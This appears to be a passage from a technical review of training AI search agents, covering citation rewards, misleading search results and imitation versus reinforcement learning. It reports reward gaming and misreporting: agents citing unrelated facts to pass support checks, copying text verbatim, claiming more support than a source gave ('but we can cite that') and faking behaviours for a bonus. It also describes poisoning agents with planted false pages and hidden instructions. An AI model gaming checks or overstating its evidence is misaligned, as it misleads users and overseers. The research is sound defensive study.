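On a benchmark of questions about scientific literature, reinforcement learning raised the precision of DR Tulu's citations from 65.3% to 90.5% and their recall from 51.6% to 71.6%. A Gemini model scored this benchmark and a GPT model supplied the training reward, so the gains were not limited to the judge used in training. DR Tulu's average score on four report-writing benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 65.6.

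### The cost in accuracy

Rewards for answers that the retrieved documents support have not reduced accuracy when they were small and secondary to correctness, but they have reduced it with larger weights or under different conditions.

In VERITAS, raising the weight on either extra reward above 0.05 lowered accuracy. Zhou and colleagues also found that phasing in the results-to-reasoning reward, rather than applying it from the start, raised exact match from 43.3%, about the same as for Search-R1, to 44.7%. But phasing it in improved the link between results and reasoning less, with a score of 69.7% instead of 76.6%.

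CaRR shows a similar limit. With the 4-billion-parameter model and the longer context, average accuracy fell from 36.6% to 32.4% when support's share of the reward was raised from 0.3 to 0.5. Giving the support reward to wrong answers as well lowered accuracy to 27.1%, below the 28.7% from rewarding outcomes alone. In a group with few right answers, a well-supported wrong answer could receive more than the group's average reward, and training then made that answer more likely.

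Shao and colleagues trained DR Tulu for 650 steps, then continued for another 650 both with and without the citation reward. The average benchmark score was 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without it, a difference too small to show that the reward lowers scores. In the main run, they switched the reward off at step 650 because it had stopped helping and was slowing training, but the citations got worse and they later had to switch it back on.

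### Citations chosen after the answer

Agents learn to pass a check on support without providing the support it was meant to measure. When Zhang and colleagues removed the requirement that facts connect to the answer, agents learned to name things that fitted individual statements but were unrelated to the answer, and average accuracy fell from 36.6% to 31.9%. Shao and colleagues give another example, in which a model copies retrieved text word for word because a copied sentence always matches its source. Their evolving criteria can penalize this copying once it appears.

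It is harder to establish whether agents choose an answer first and then look for something to cite. One BrowseComp question asks for the nationality of a journalist whom a spy helped with a novel. After 37 rounds, the agent trained on outcomes had not identified the spy. It decided to answer "American", then picked a page saying that the novelist David Ignatius is an American journalist. The page supported that claim about Ignatius, but nothing linked him to the spy, and the right answer was Australian. A reward for citations can't have caused this behaviour, because the agent had never received one and had learned to include citations by imitation.

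CaRR would give this response no reward because its answer is wrong. The agent trained with CaRR answered the same question correctly, but it also claimed more support from a source than the source gave. The question says that another spy revealed his identity to a group of foreign officers, while the article the agent had found described a meeting with an old acquaintance. The agent noticed the difference and wrote "but we can cite that". Zhang and colleagues present this agent's response as fully solving the question.

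People often add their references last, which is harmless if the evidence determined the answer. But an agent that remembers the answer and then finds a page for every fact gets the same CaRR score as one that worked the answer out from those pages. The first agent still gives the user a chain of evidence to check. None of the experiments on VERITAS, CaRR and DR Tulu removed or altered pages to test whether the agents relied on them.

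The judges' accuracy on the trained models' output is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues checked their judge by hand on ten rollouts and found that it judged 95.1% of the statements correctly. All ten rollouts came from the model before reinforcement learning had rewarded it for satisfying the judge.

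## Misleading and false search results

A cited page can fully support an answer and still be false. Search results can mislead an agent in several ways, shown here for the question "Who is the company's chief executive?"

| Kind of result | Example | What could reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | A page about the company's products | The page itself |
| True but misapplied | A page naming the head of a subsidiary | A careful reading of the page |
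| Outdated | A page naming the previous chief executive | Its date, or a newer page |
| Contradictory | Two current pages naming different people | Reading both, although this doesn't show which is right |
| Deliberately false | A page written to name the wrong person | Other sources |

Search results can lower a model's accuracy even when they are true. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, rewrote benchmark questions so that their answers changed, then added accurate documents about the rewritten versions to the search collection. Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy on the original questions fell by 5.9 points on average and by up to 17.3 points.

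An irrelevant page leaves the question open, so the agent at least has a reason to search again. A false page seems to settle it. To reject the page, the agent has to keep searching when it already appears to have the answer, find the true evidence, notice the conflict and decide which side to believe. *DRNoise* (2026) gives a simple model of this. Suppose that refuting a false claim takes m further searches, and that the agent stops with probability s before each one and repeats the claim whenever it stops early. Then:

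p(false answer) = 1 − (1 − s)^m

If s is 0.2 and m is 4, the agent gives the false answer 59% of the time, even if it always answers correctly once it finds the refutation. Raising the limit on searches doesn't help, because the agent stops before it reaches the limit.

### The incentive to trust the first answer

Suppose the top passage gives the right answer to 95% of the training questions. A model that always gives that answer gets an average reward of 0.95, so checking can add at most 0.05. The actual gain is smaller because checks sometimes fail and sometimes introduce errors. If checking corrects 60% of the wrong answers but makes 2% of the right ones wrong, it adds 0.03 to the average reward and subtracts 0.019, for a net gain of 0.011.

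GRPO would also rarely reinforce checking. When the top passage is right, rollouts that trust it and rollouts that check it usually earn the same reward, so the group has no effect on training. Suppose that on the other 5% of questions, one rollout in ten checks the passage, with the same 60% success rate. Only 27% of groups of five would then contain a right answer, or about 1.3% of all groups. A penalty for searching would make checking even harder to reinforce, because GRPO magnifies the penalty when every answer in a group is right.

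The 95% is an illustration, but the real figure for the web may be close to it. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, examined 8,933 top-ranked results for typical user queries and found that 4.3% came from content farms or similar low-credibility sites, though such pages are not always wrong. Some subjects can be much worse than the average. If someone promotes false pages about one product or person, the top result may be wrong for most questions on that subject, but the agent still has the habit of trusting it without checking, which it learned when checking rarely increased its reward.

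### Copies of a false claim

Few experiments with false pages use agents known to have been trained with outcome rewards. *EchoSpec* tested seven such agents on 1,114 multi-hop questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue. It added one, three or eight paraphrases of a false claim to the Wikipedia collection and left the page with the right answer in place. Agents could search four times and received three passages per search, so eight paraphrases could easily fill the results.

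The first three columns of numbers show how often an agent switched to the false answer on questions it had answered correctly without the copies. The last column shows its accuracy on all questions. AWA-RL is the agent from *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained with a reward for abstaining.

| Agent | Switched, 1 copy (%) | Switched, 3 copies (%) | Switched, 8 copies (%) | Right with 8 copies (%) |
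|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no search training | 41.9 | 57.2 | 58.8 | 5.5 |
| Search-R1 | 46.0 | 63.3 | 69.1 | 6.8 |
| ZeroSearch | 53.0 | 69.6 | 72.9 | 3.8 |
| AutoRefine (instruct) | 47.8 | 63.0 | 72.2 | 8.8 |
| AutoRefine (base) | 40.5 | 57.2 | 59.8 | 12.5 |
| ReSearch | 43.5 | 64.5 | 68.9 | 9.4 |
| R1-Searcher | 33.3 | 54.2 | 61.9 | 12.5 |
| AWA-RL | 48.4 | 55.6 | 58.6 | 6.0 |

*EchoSpec* concludes that outcome rewards make agents more likely to follow false copies. With eight copies, five of the seven agents switched more often than the untrained model, by 3 to 14 points, and the other two switched about as often. But these agents differ in their prompts and training data. A closer comparison tested the same model before and after training with exact match as the reward. Its switch rate rose from 58.8% to 67.7% with eight copies but fell from 41.9% to 35.2% with one. The training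 therefore seems to have made the model more resistant to a single false page but less resistant to many.

This appears to happen because agents stop searching once a passage states an answer. Eight copies reduced Search-R1's searches from 2.49 per question to about 1.9, and the drop was almost the same when the copies stated the right answer. The copies also displace the true source, which the model trained with exact match retrieved on 72% of the questions with one copy but on only 31% with eight. With eight copies, that model gave the false answer 34% of the time when it had retrieved the true source and 82% of the time when it hadn't. Some of this gap may arise because the true source is easier to find on easier questions.

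### One false page among many true ones

General-purpose models with search tools are vulnerable too. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four invented webs totaling 15,476 articles and removed questions that GPT-5 could answer from memory. They placed one false article at the top of the first search results. One question is about the maximum penalty under an invented law. At least four articles give it as $2.5 million, while the false one gives it as $8.7 million and calls the true figure a common mistake.

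*DRNoise* makes the correct answer harder to find. In one of its 100 tasks, the agent has to find the supplier that held a valid safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The agent can work this out from two sets of records, but no single record states the answer. The false page is a short trade review that directly names another supplier.

| Test | Model | Right without the false page (%) | Right with it (%) |
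|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and Ozgur | GPT-5 | 65.1 | 18.2 |
| Shah and Ozgur | o3 | 48.4 | 16.7 |
| Shah and Ozgur | GPT-4o | 27.2 | 3.8 |
| *DRNoise* | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 |
| *DRNoise* | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 |
| *DRNoise* | GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 |

GPT-5 hardly searched more when a source was false (6.61 tool calls, compared with 6.45), although the prompt told it to be skeptical and compare sources. The models also remained highly confident in their wrong answers. In one run, GPT-4o read only the false article and answered $8.7 million with a stated confidence of 90%. On a sample of 50 questions, people using the same search tool answered 98% correctly without the false article and 93% with it, so the questions were answerable.

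In *DRNoise*, GPT-5.4 searched 4.5 times when the false page was present, compared with 7.1 times when it wasn't. Every run retrieved at least one true record, but the share that retrieved a complete set fell from 45% to 16%. When the researchers gave the model all the records along with the false page, it answered 91% of the tasks correctly, so it can usually reject the false claim if it doesn't have to collect the evidence itself. These tests don't isolate the effect of outcome rewards, because neither controls how the models were trained.

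Dong and colleagues used real Google results and added one unreliable page to the results of the first search. Their 300 cases cover false information, biased content, advertising, harmful advice and pages with hidden instructions for the agent. GPT-4.1-mini gave the unsafe response 90.5% of the time when the software searched once for the user's question, 77.8% when the model could make up to three searches of its own, and 57.4% in a longer research process. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its own searches, the rate was 4.6%. False information did the most damage of the five risks. The 17 tested models were general chat and reasoning models, and the researchers kept only cases that had already fooled a small model, Qwen3-8B. The rates therefore measure how vulnerable the models are to these pages and don't estimate how often ordinary users are misled.

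Agents are misled more often as the share of false documents grows, but the increase is less than proportional. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) reports that five agents were misled at an average rate of 40.2% when 10% of the documents were false, 55.8% at 30% and 57.9% at 50%.

False pages can easily enter live search results when no other pages cover the topic. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) tested this by publishing three posts on public websites about each of ten invented, harmless topics. Over the following week, ten commercial AI-search services cited at least one of these posts in 32.4% of 2,100 responses and repeated an invented detail in 28.8%. Since no true pages about these topics existed, the experiment doesn't show whether the services would have favored the posts over better evidence.

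### Comparing independent sources

Looking for a second source, as is usually advised, adds nothing if that source copied the first. Suppose each source is wrong 10% of the time. Three sources that make their mistakes independently are all wrong only 0.1% of the time, but if two of them copied the third, all three are wrong 10% of the time.

Search agents often fail to distinguish independent sources from pages that repeat the same source. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 responses from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao, all of which had passed a check of the final answer. In 33.2% of them, the agent cited several pages that all traced back to one origin, such as the same press release. Another 12.5% ignored a conflict between sources.

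They then trained a model to judge these failures and used its verdicts as the reward for an agent that learned to write answers from a fixed set of search results. A separate judge scored 512 of the agent's answers before and after training. The share that cited at least two independent sources for the main claim rose from 31% to 62%. Among the answers that met this standard, the share that ignored a conflict barely changed (39% before, 35% after). The reward did not depend on whether answers were correct, and the agent couldn't search for a second source if all its results had the same origin.

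Software can also look for copies before the agent reads them. In the *EchoSpec* tests, removing near-duplicates didn't help, because the copies were paraphrases. TrustRAG, which groups similar passages and filters out suspicious groups, reduced the untrained model's switching rate from 58.8% to 22.8% with eight copies. With one copy, the rate fell only from 41.9% to 35.4%, because a single false page has no similar copies to be grouped with.

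More searching helps if the later results are different. When Dong and colleagues forced GPT-4.1-mini to search three times, it gave the unsafe response in 49.9% of cases. Forcing nine searches lowered the rate to 36.7%, but when the model was allowed nine searches and not forced to use them, the rate was 74.3% because it usually stopped early. Their unreliable page appeared only in the first search, which makes further searching especially useful. Where the false copies remained in the collection, forcing Search-R1 to search at least three times lowered its rate of switching only from 69.1% to 55.5%.

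### Judging the source

An agent can also give more weight to reliable publishers. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) finds that models prefer more credible sources, but that repeating a claim can reverse this preference. Telling the models about this effect wasn't enough to prevent it. Fine-tuning combined with prompts about credibility made them largely ignore repetition.

Models often can judge a page only by how it presents itself. In *DRNoise*, among tasks GPT-5.4 could otherwise solve, it adopted a false claim 54% of the time when the claim appeared in a hesitant forum post, 84% when it appeared in a trade review, and 83% when it appeared in what looked like an official audit report. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that models weigh a statement differently depending on its claimed source, even if nothing confirms that the statement came from there. Tone can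 also mislead them. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, false documents misled agents more often when written in a neutral news style (54.8%) than in a professorial style (42.4%) or as rumors (36.9%).

Models can sometimes recognize an unreliable page and still follow it. In the *SafeSearch* tests, GPT-4.1-mini caught 44.2% of the unreliable pages when used as a separate filter, which roughly halved the rate of unsafe responses. But a warning in the agent's own prompt had little effect. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) also found that agents writing longer research reports adopted false conclusions from material that models had consistently classified as misleading when asked to check it.

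Specific instructions work better than general ones, but whoever writes them has to anticipate the deception. In one set of *DRNoise* runs, a general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's accuracy with the false page from 12% to 28%. Instructions that distinguished summaries from underlying records raised it to 64–67%. They would help less if the underlying record were forged.

### Consulting memory

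A model that learned the answer in training has a source that search results can't alter. In *Rethinking All Evidence* (2025), the model compares the retrieved documents with what it learned in training and writes out any conflicts before it answers. In the *RAG-Stress* tests, reward-trained agents adopted planted answers less often when they were allowed to rely on what they had learned in training, but they still did so in more than a third of cases.

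A model can't use its memory to check facts it never learned, and these are the main reason to search. Outdated memory can also lead an agent to reject a correct page about something that has changed. Models also more readily adopt a false answer they already find plausible, according to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*. If a model is unsure which of two people directed a film, a page naming the wrong one can easily convince it. Tests that plant arbitrary wrong answers may therefore underestimate how often false pages mislead models.

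### Training on noisy and false results

ZeroSearch's agent had the highest rate of switching in the *EchoSpec* tests at every number of copies, even though it was trained with noisy documents. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise, but the design of the training could explain the result. The noisy documents are unhelpful but not false, so a model can earn high rewards by ignoring passages without an answer and trusting those that state one, a rule that fails when the stated answer is false.

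To learn to resist false search results, a model needs training examples in which a passage clearly states a wrong answer and the model loses reward for trusting it. *ATM* (2024) created such examples for a model that answers from supplied documents. It trained a second model to fabricate documents that made the right answer less probable, while the first learned to answer correctly despite them. The answering model did not control the search, so it couldn't learn to look for better evidence.

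*EchoSpec* trains the search itself, in two stages. In the first, the model imitates successful searches by a 32-billion-parameter model that had been told which articles to look for, with the hint removed from the text. In the second, it practices on altered versions of the Wikipedia collection. Some contain copies of a false claim and others contain copies of the true one in the same wording, so the model can't rely on style. In others, the researchers changed or deleted the original evidence. The main reward has five outcomes:

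| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer, and the agent retrieved the original evidence | 1 |
| Abstention when that evidence has been deleted | 1 |
| Right answer without the original evidence | 0.25 |
| Abstention when the question has an answer | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −0.1 |

A separate bonus rewards the agent for finding the original evidence and the articles that lead to it. The software also hides passages that earlier searches have returned. Unlike GRPO, the method does not divide by the group's standard deviation, because doing so would magnify the small penalty for wrong answers.

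| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Switched, 1 copy (%) | Switched, 8 copies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 58.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 45.4 | 69.4 |
| Imitation only | 20.8 | 47.2 |
| Both | 14.3 | 28.9 |

Reinforcement learning alone made the model more likely to follow the copies. It can strengthen only what the model already does some of the time, and the untrained model rarely searches past the copies to the original source. After imitation had taught the model to do so, reinforcement learning produced a large improvement, which carried over to two retrievers that the model had not used in training.

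Even so, the fully trained model answered only 16.7% of the questions correctly when eight copies were present, up from 5.5% before training. It also abstained on 27.8% of questions for which evidence was available. It was trained and tested on the same kinds of planted claims in a Wikipedia collection, so its resistance to other kinds of deception, or to manipulated rankings on the live web, is unknown.

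## Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

In the *EchoSpec* experiments, reinforcement learning taught a model to search past false pages only after the model had imitated searches that did so. Some researchers treat imitation and reinforcement learning as rivals, and others use them one after the other. The two methods have different strengths because they learn from different rollouts.

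### What each method learns from

In imitation, the model learns from finished examples, usually rollouts by a person or a stronger model. Training maximizes this quantity:

sum of ln p(token) over the reasoning, queries and answer in each example

*OpenSearch-VL* (2026) trains an agent by imitation on 36,592 rollouts that combine text and images. It leaves the search results out of the loss, as Search-R1 does in reinforcement learning. All the other tokens have the same weight, so the model learns to copy a pointless query as faithfully as a useful one.

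Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own rollouts and multiplies each token's contribution to the loss by its advantage. Rejection sampling lies between imitation and reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at each question, a program discards those with wrong answers, and the model is trained to imitate the rest.

| Method | Who makes the attempts | Right attempts | Wrong attempts |
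|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | A person or another model | Copied | Copied too, unless someone removes them |
| Rejection sampling | Usually the model itself, before training | Copied | Discarded |
| GRPO | The model itself, throughout training | Made more likely | Made less likely |

The first update in rejection sampling is essentially the same as in REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0, because both raise the probability of correct attempts and ignore incorrect ones. Later updates differ because reinforcement learning keeps collecting new attempts from the improved model.

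Rejection sampling also gives more weight to easy questions. With five attempts per question, a question that the model solves 90% of the time supplies 4.5 examples on average, and one that it solves 10% of the time supplies 0.5. Under GRPO, a group has no effect if all five attempts succeed, which happens 59% of the time for the easy question. A lone success on the hard question gets an advantage of +2.

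Learning from its own attempts could teach a model to recover from mistakes. A skilled teacher writes few bad queries, so a model that copies the teacher rarely sees what to do after one. Suppose that at 5% of steps the model makes a mistake the teacher would not have made. About 40% of its ten-step rollouts then contain at least one such mistake. In reinforcement learning, the model practises continuing from these mistakes. If it rewrites a bad query and succeeds in one rollout but gives up in another, training reinforces the rewriting.

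However, outcome rewards can't reinforce a behaviour that the model never produces. If a model checks a second source in 1% of its rollouts, only 8% of groups of eight rollouts contain such a check. If training on examples first raises the rate to 30%, 94% of groups do. To be reinforced, the check also has to lead to a right answer that some of the other rollouts in the group miss.

### Search-R1's comparisons

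Jin and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train a 7-billion-parameter model, which averaged less than half of Search-R1's score. Both learned from the same questions, but the supervised model probably had no access to search. On PopQA, it scored slightly below an untrained model answering from memory and far below a model that answered after a single retrieval. Natural Questions and HotpotQA supply questions and answers, while imitating a search agent requires complete rollouts with reasoning, queries and results, as *SAGE* points out. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well a model can learn to search by imitation.

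A fairer comparison is with the models that Jin and colleagues trained with rewards but without a search engine. The table shows their published exact-match scores, averaged separately over the two datasets that supplied training questions and the five that did not.

| Model and method, all without search | Two training datasets (%) | Five other datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained | 15.9 | 19.0 |
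| 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 26.8 | 18.2 |
| 7B base, reward training | 27.0 | 27.9 |
| 14B, untrained | 20.8 | 23.5 |
| 14B, supervised fine-tuning | 30.5 | 22.9 |
| 14B base, reward training | 33.8 | 36.5 |

At 7 billion parameters, reward training and supervised training did equally well on the familiar datasets, but only reward training improved scores on the unfamiliar ones. The reward may not fully explain this difference, because the reward-trained models also wrote out their reasoning before answering. If the supervised models learned only to produce short reference answers, they had no practice at working an answer out.

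Jin and colleagues' test of rejection sampling comes closer to comparing imitation with reinforcement learning for search. They sampled five attempts per question from the instruct model, kept the correct ones and trained on them. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model averaged 34.8%, above the 30.4% for a single retrieval. Since the attempts came from the instruct model, the closest comparison is with the instruct version of Search-R1, which scored 38.5%. Search-R1's 3.7-point lead is only slightly larger than the gap that appeared when other researchers retrained it.

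Jin and colleagues did not match the compute used for PPO and rejection sampling, but rejection sampling probably had enough attempts. PPO used about 256,000 rollouts (500 steps of 512), while five attempts at each of the roughly 170,000 training questions would give rejection sampling about 850,000. Reinforcement learning's advantage more likely came from using fresh attempts by an improving model, or from learning from failures as well as successes.

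### Other tests, and unfamiliar search engines

Two other papers compare the methods more directly, and both found that reinforcement learning worked better. *MemSearcher* (2025) trains an agent that keeps a short memory of what it has found. Reinforcement learning gave better results than imitating a larger model in the same framework. *MemSearcher* notes that larger models are poor teachers here because they had not been trained to manage this kind of memory. A better teacher might therefore have narrowed the gap. *MMSearch-R1* (2025), whose agent answers questions about images, reports that reinforcement learning improved scores more than imitation did across five datasets and made better use of its training data.

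Agents trained by reinforcement learning also transfer to search engines they have not used before. R1-Searcher was trained with a local copy of Wikipedia, and Song and colleagues report an 18.2% improvement on Bamboogle when they switched it to Google. Their later paper, R1-Searcher++, reports that Search-R1 also worked with live search, with 67.2% of its Bamboogle answers judged correct. But these tests did not make the same switch with a model trained by imitation, so they can't show that reinforcement learning transfers better. Part of the improvement also comes from Google, which finds more than the local index does.

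*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) questions the common conclusion from such results that supervised fine-tuning memorizes while reinforcement learning generalizes, because the experiments behind that conclusion vary so much. One influential comparison used examples without long reasoning, and another trained for relatively few passes through the data. Search-R1's supervised baseline has a similar weakness if its examples contained no reasoning.

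### Teaching behaviours before rewarding answers

The most detailed study of how the two methods work together is *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them*, by Jiahe Jin, Abhijay Paladugu and Chenyan Xiong. They collected 500 questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B did not. Language models compared the two models' rollouts on each question, listed what seemed to explain the success, and merged the lists into four behaviours: information verification, authority evaluation (of conflicting sources), adaptive search and error recovery.

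Every successful rollout came from Gemini and every failure from Qwen, so some of these behaviours may just be typical of Gemini. Teaching them to a model would better test whether they help.

The researchers had Gemini produce ten rollouts for each question in a training set and used a language model to select those that showed all four behaviours. The small model first learned to imitate these rollouts, then trained with GRPO for 300 training steps, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For comparison, other versions first imitated either random Gemini rollouts or only those with right answers, a form of rejection sampling that uses a stronger model's rollouts. Each set of rollouts contained about 20,000 steps.

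The table gives average scores for Qwen3-1.7B on three web research benchmarks: GAIA, WebWalkerQA and Humanity's Last Exam.

| Examples imitated first | Right answers in the examples (%) | Steps per example | Score before reinforcement learning | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 7.7 | 13.9 |
| Random | 40.0 | 4.6 | 12.5 | 18.4 |
| Right answers | 100 | 3.9 | 12.6 | 20.0 |
| Four behaviours | 49.8 | 6.8 | 11.8 | 22.3 |
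| Four behaviours, right answers | 100 | 5.9 | 11.3 | 23.6 |
| Four behaviours, wrong answers | 0 | 7.6 | 9.3 | 23.5 |

Every kind of imitation helped, and the benefit remained after reinforcement learning. However, the version without examples had no help from Gemini and received no extra training to make up for the missing stage, so the results do not show that imitation is a better use of computing.

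Selecting examples for the four behaviours added less than imitation itself. Imitating these examples scored 2.3 points higher than imitating examples selected for right answers, with almost no difference on WebWalkerQA (37.2% compared with 36.8%) and a difference of four questions out of 103 on GAIA. The lead was similar for a second model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, at 19.9 compared with 17.4. The published average for the lower score is 13.3, but its three benchmark scores average 17.4. On seven easier question-answering datasets, imitating examples of the four behaviours raised the final score from 61.7 without imitation to 65.5 for Qwen, and from 66.4 to 70.9 for Llama.

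### Good behaviour with wrong answers

In this experiment, the behaviours in the examples mattered more than whether the answers were correct. The last two rows of the table compare models that imitated examples showing all four behaviours, one with only right answers and the other with only wrong ones. The model that imitated wrong answers started 2 points behind, but the two models scored the same after reinforcement learning. When all the examples had right answers, selecting for the four behaviours raised the final score from 20.0 to 23.6.

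The wrong answers may have done so little harm because few training examples contained them and reinforcement learning then discouraged them directly. The researchers treated each step as a separate example, and these rollouts averaged 7.6 steps, so only about one example in eight contained a wrong answer. The rest showed how to search, read results and change course. Without the reinforcement learning stage, the correctness of the answers in the training examples would still have mattered.

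The experiment doesn't show which feature of the examples helped. The rollouts with all four behaviours were also longer, and a model that learns to take more steps has more chances to find the answer. The researchers could have tested this with long rollouts that had few of the behaviours, or with wrong answers that had none. They compared 10,000 steps from rollouts selected for all four behaviours with the same number from rollouts selected only for verification. The final scores were 19.7 and 17.4, respectively, but the researchers don't say whether the two sets of rollouts were equally long. The wrong-answer test also used only one small model.

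Measurements during training suggest how imitation helped. After imitating the four behaviours, the model took more steps and was more likely to solve a question at least once in eight attempts, which gives GRPO more successes to reinforce. Its choices also stayed varied during reinforcement learning. Without imitation, the model's entropy, which measures this variety, collapsed quickly and its accuracy levelled off early. This model learned the required format within 20 training steps, so poor formatting was not the cause.

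### Whether reinforcement learning teaches recovery

Rewarding answers did not teach the four behaviours to a model that had not imitated them. After reinforcement learning alone, the share of Qwen's rollouts with error recovery fell from 39.7% to 11.2%, and the share with authority evaluation fell from 18.1% to 9.8%. The fall in error recovery is evidence against the idea that a model naturally learns to recover by practising on its own mistakes. But the measure includes rollouts with no mistake to correct, so part of this fall could be due to the model making fewer mistakes.

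Jin, Paladugu and Xiong also rewarded the behaviours directly, adding 0.1 for each one that appeared in a rollout. Error recovery then appeared in 86.5% of rollouts, but the GAIA score was only 7.8%, compared with 16.3% for the outcome reward alone (11.7% in their main results). They conclude that the model imitated the behaviours superficially to earn the bonus. GRPO's normalization probably magnified the bonus, as it does other small rewards.

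A better measure of recovery counts only the cases where something has gone wrong. *Glance-or-Gaze* (2026) uses this measure for an agent that selects part of an image before searching. When its first selection was wrong, the agent reconsidered 30% of the time after imitation training alone and 70% of the time after further training with reinforcement learning. It also chose the right part more often after reinforcement learning (75% compared with 59%). Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen recovery considerably when the model already recovers some of the time.

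### Why larger systems use both

Search-R1 learned to search without any examples, but it had only one tool and its questions seldom needed more than a few searches. Reinforcement learning alone often fails on harder tasks. In *ACLArena* (2026), applying it directly to search led to fewer correctly formatted outputs and more rollouts that exceeded the length limit. In *Internalizing the Future* (2026), late in training, the model stopped searching and guessed the answer. *Plan Before Search* (2026) attributes such failures to missing sub-skills that the full task requires. It also finds that a small model can supply the examples to imitate, so imitation doesn't always require a stronger teacher.

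*Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes one of the best-documented large systems, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model has 30.5 billion parameters, of which it uses 3.3 billion for each token. Its developers give a separate reason for each of three stages:

| Stage | What the model learns from | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | A large synthetic collection of questions, plans, reasoning and decisions | To make the behaviour of an agent familiar before the main training |
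| Imitation | Selected rollouts by strong open models | To establish reliable research habits and tool use |
| Reinforcement learning | Its own attempts, with a reward of 1 or 0 | To explore strategies beyond those in the examples |

Mid-training uses ordinary next-token prediction and includes some general text so that the model keeps its other abilities. The developers argue that most models have seen almost no research tasks before this point, and that learning research skills and good conduct at the same time creates conflicts. They also argue that a model trained only to copy examples tends to mimic them without exploring.

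Imitation also prepares the model for reinforcement learning. Since the model already follows the format, the developers use no format reward. They have it attempt each question several times and remove questions it always solves or always fails. As training continues, they replace questions that have become too easy with harder ones from the original set.

Chen and colleagues were even more selective. Their 8-billion-parameter model first imitated about 8,100 rollouts, after which more than 98.5% of its tool calls had the right format. They then used reinforcement learning on only 649 questions, which the model already solved about half the time, so a group of 16 answers to the same question almost always included both right and wrong ones.

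One Tongyi experiment shows how reinforcement learning adapts a model in ways that fixed examples can't. The developers trained versions with context limits of 32,000, 48,000 and 64,000 tokens on questions chosen to suit the largest limit. The 64,000-token version learned to write longer rollouts and earned the highest reward. The 32,000-token version wrote shorter rollouts as training went on, because long attempts ran out of space and earned nothing. In the imitation stage, by contrast, over a fifth of the examples were longer than 32,000 tokens.

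### What each stage adds

The Tongyi report shows that reward rose steadily during reinforcement learning while entropy stayed stable. It doesn't test the system with one of its stages removed or show how good the model would have been with more imitation instead, so evidence about the separate stages has to come from other systems.

*Youtu-LLM* (2025) tested mid-training by comparing two versions of a small model, only one of which had first trained on up to 340 billion tokens of agent behaviour. This mid-training raised scores on a test of agent skills by more than 6%, and the advantage remained after both versions received the same later training.

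In *InfoAgent* (2025), a model made fewer tool calls during reinforcement learning if it had not first imitated example rollouts. Models that imitated rollouts with at least ten tool calls were more accurate on hard benchmarks, but often used up their context with unnecessary calls. Those that imitated shorter rollouts searched too little.

*HybridResearcher* (2026) tracks a model through imitation and then reinforcement learning. The untrained model made 38.6 searches per rollout but opened a page for only about 29% of them. Imitation nearly halved the number of searches and made the model read far more pages. Reinforcement learning then cut exact repeats of queries by 63% and made queries longer and more specific. It also made the model better at using evidence. On one benchmark, when a correct answer appeared in the search results, the model used it 27.2% of the time, up from 18.5%, without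 longer rollouts. The model still missed most of the correct answers it had found.

Reinforcement learning does not always improve on imitation, however, as the CaRR experiments showed with contexts longer than those used in training.

Imitation alone can also match systems that use both imitation and reinforcement learning. *RE-TRAC* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate rollouts in which GLM-4.7 searches in several rounds and summarizes each one for the next. The trained model matched or beat InfoAgent and another agent trained with large-scale reinforcement learning.

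*Harness-1* (2026) and *Harness-Search* (2026) provide a closer comparison, because both start from the same 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model. *Harness-1* uses imitation to teach the model to use its software and reinforcement learning to improve its search decisions. *Harness-Search* uses only imitation, with 1,132 examples, and scores higher than *Harness-1* on every measure it reports. But its examples came from a newer teacher model (GPT-5.5 instead of GPT-5.4), and its software divides the work between several agents. Either difference could outweigh what reinforcement learning added to *Harness-1*.
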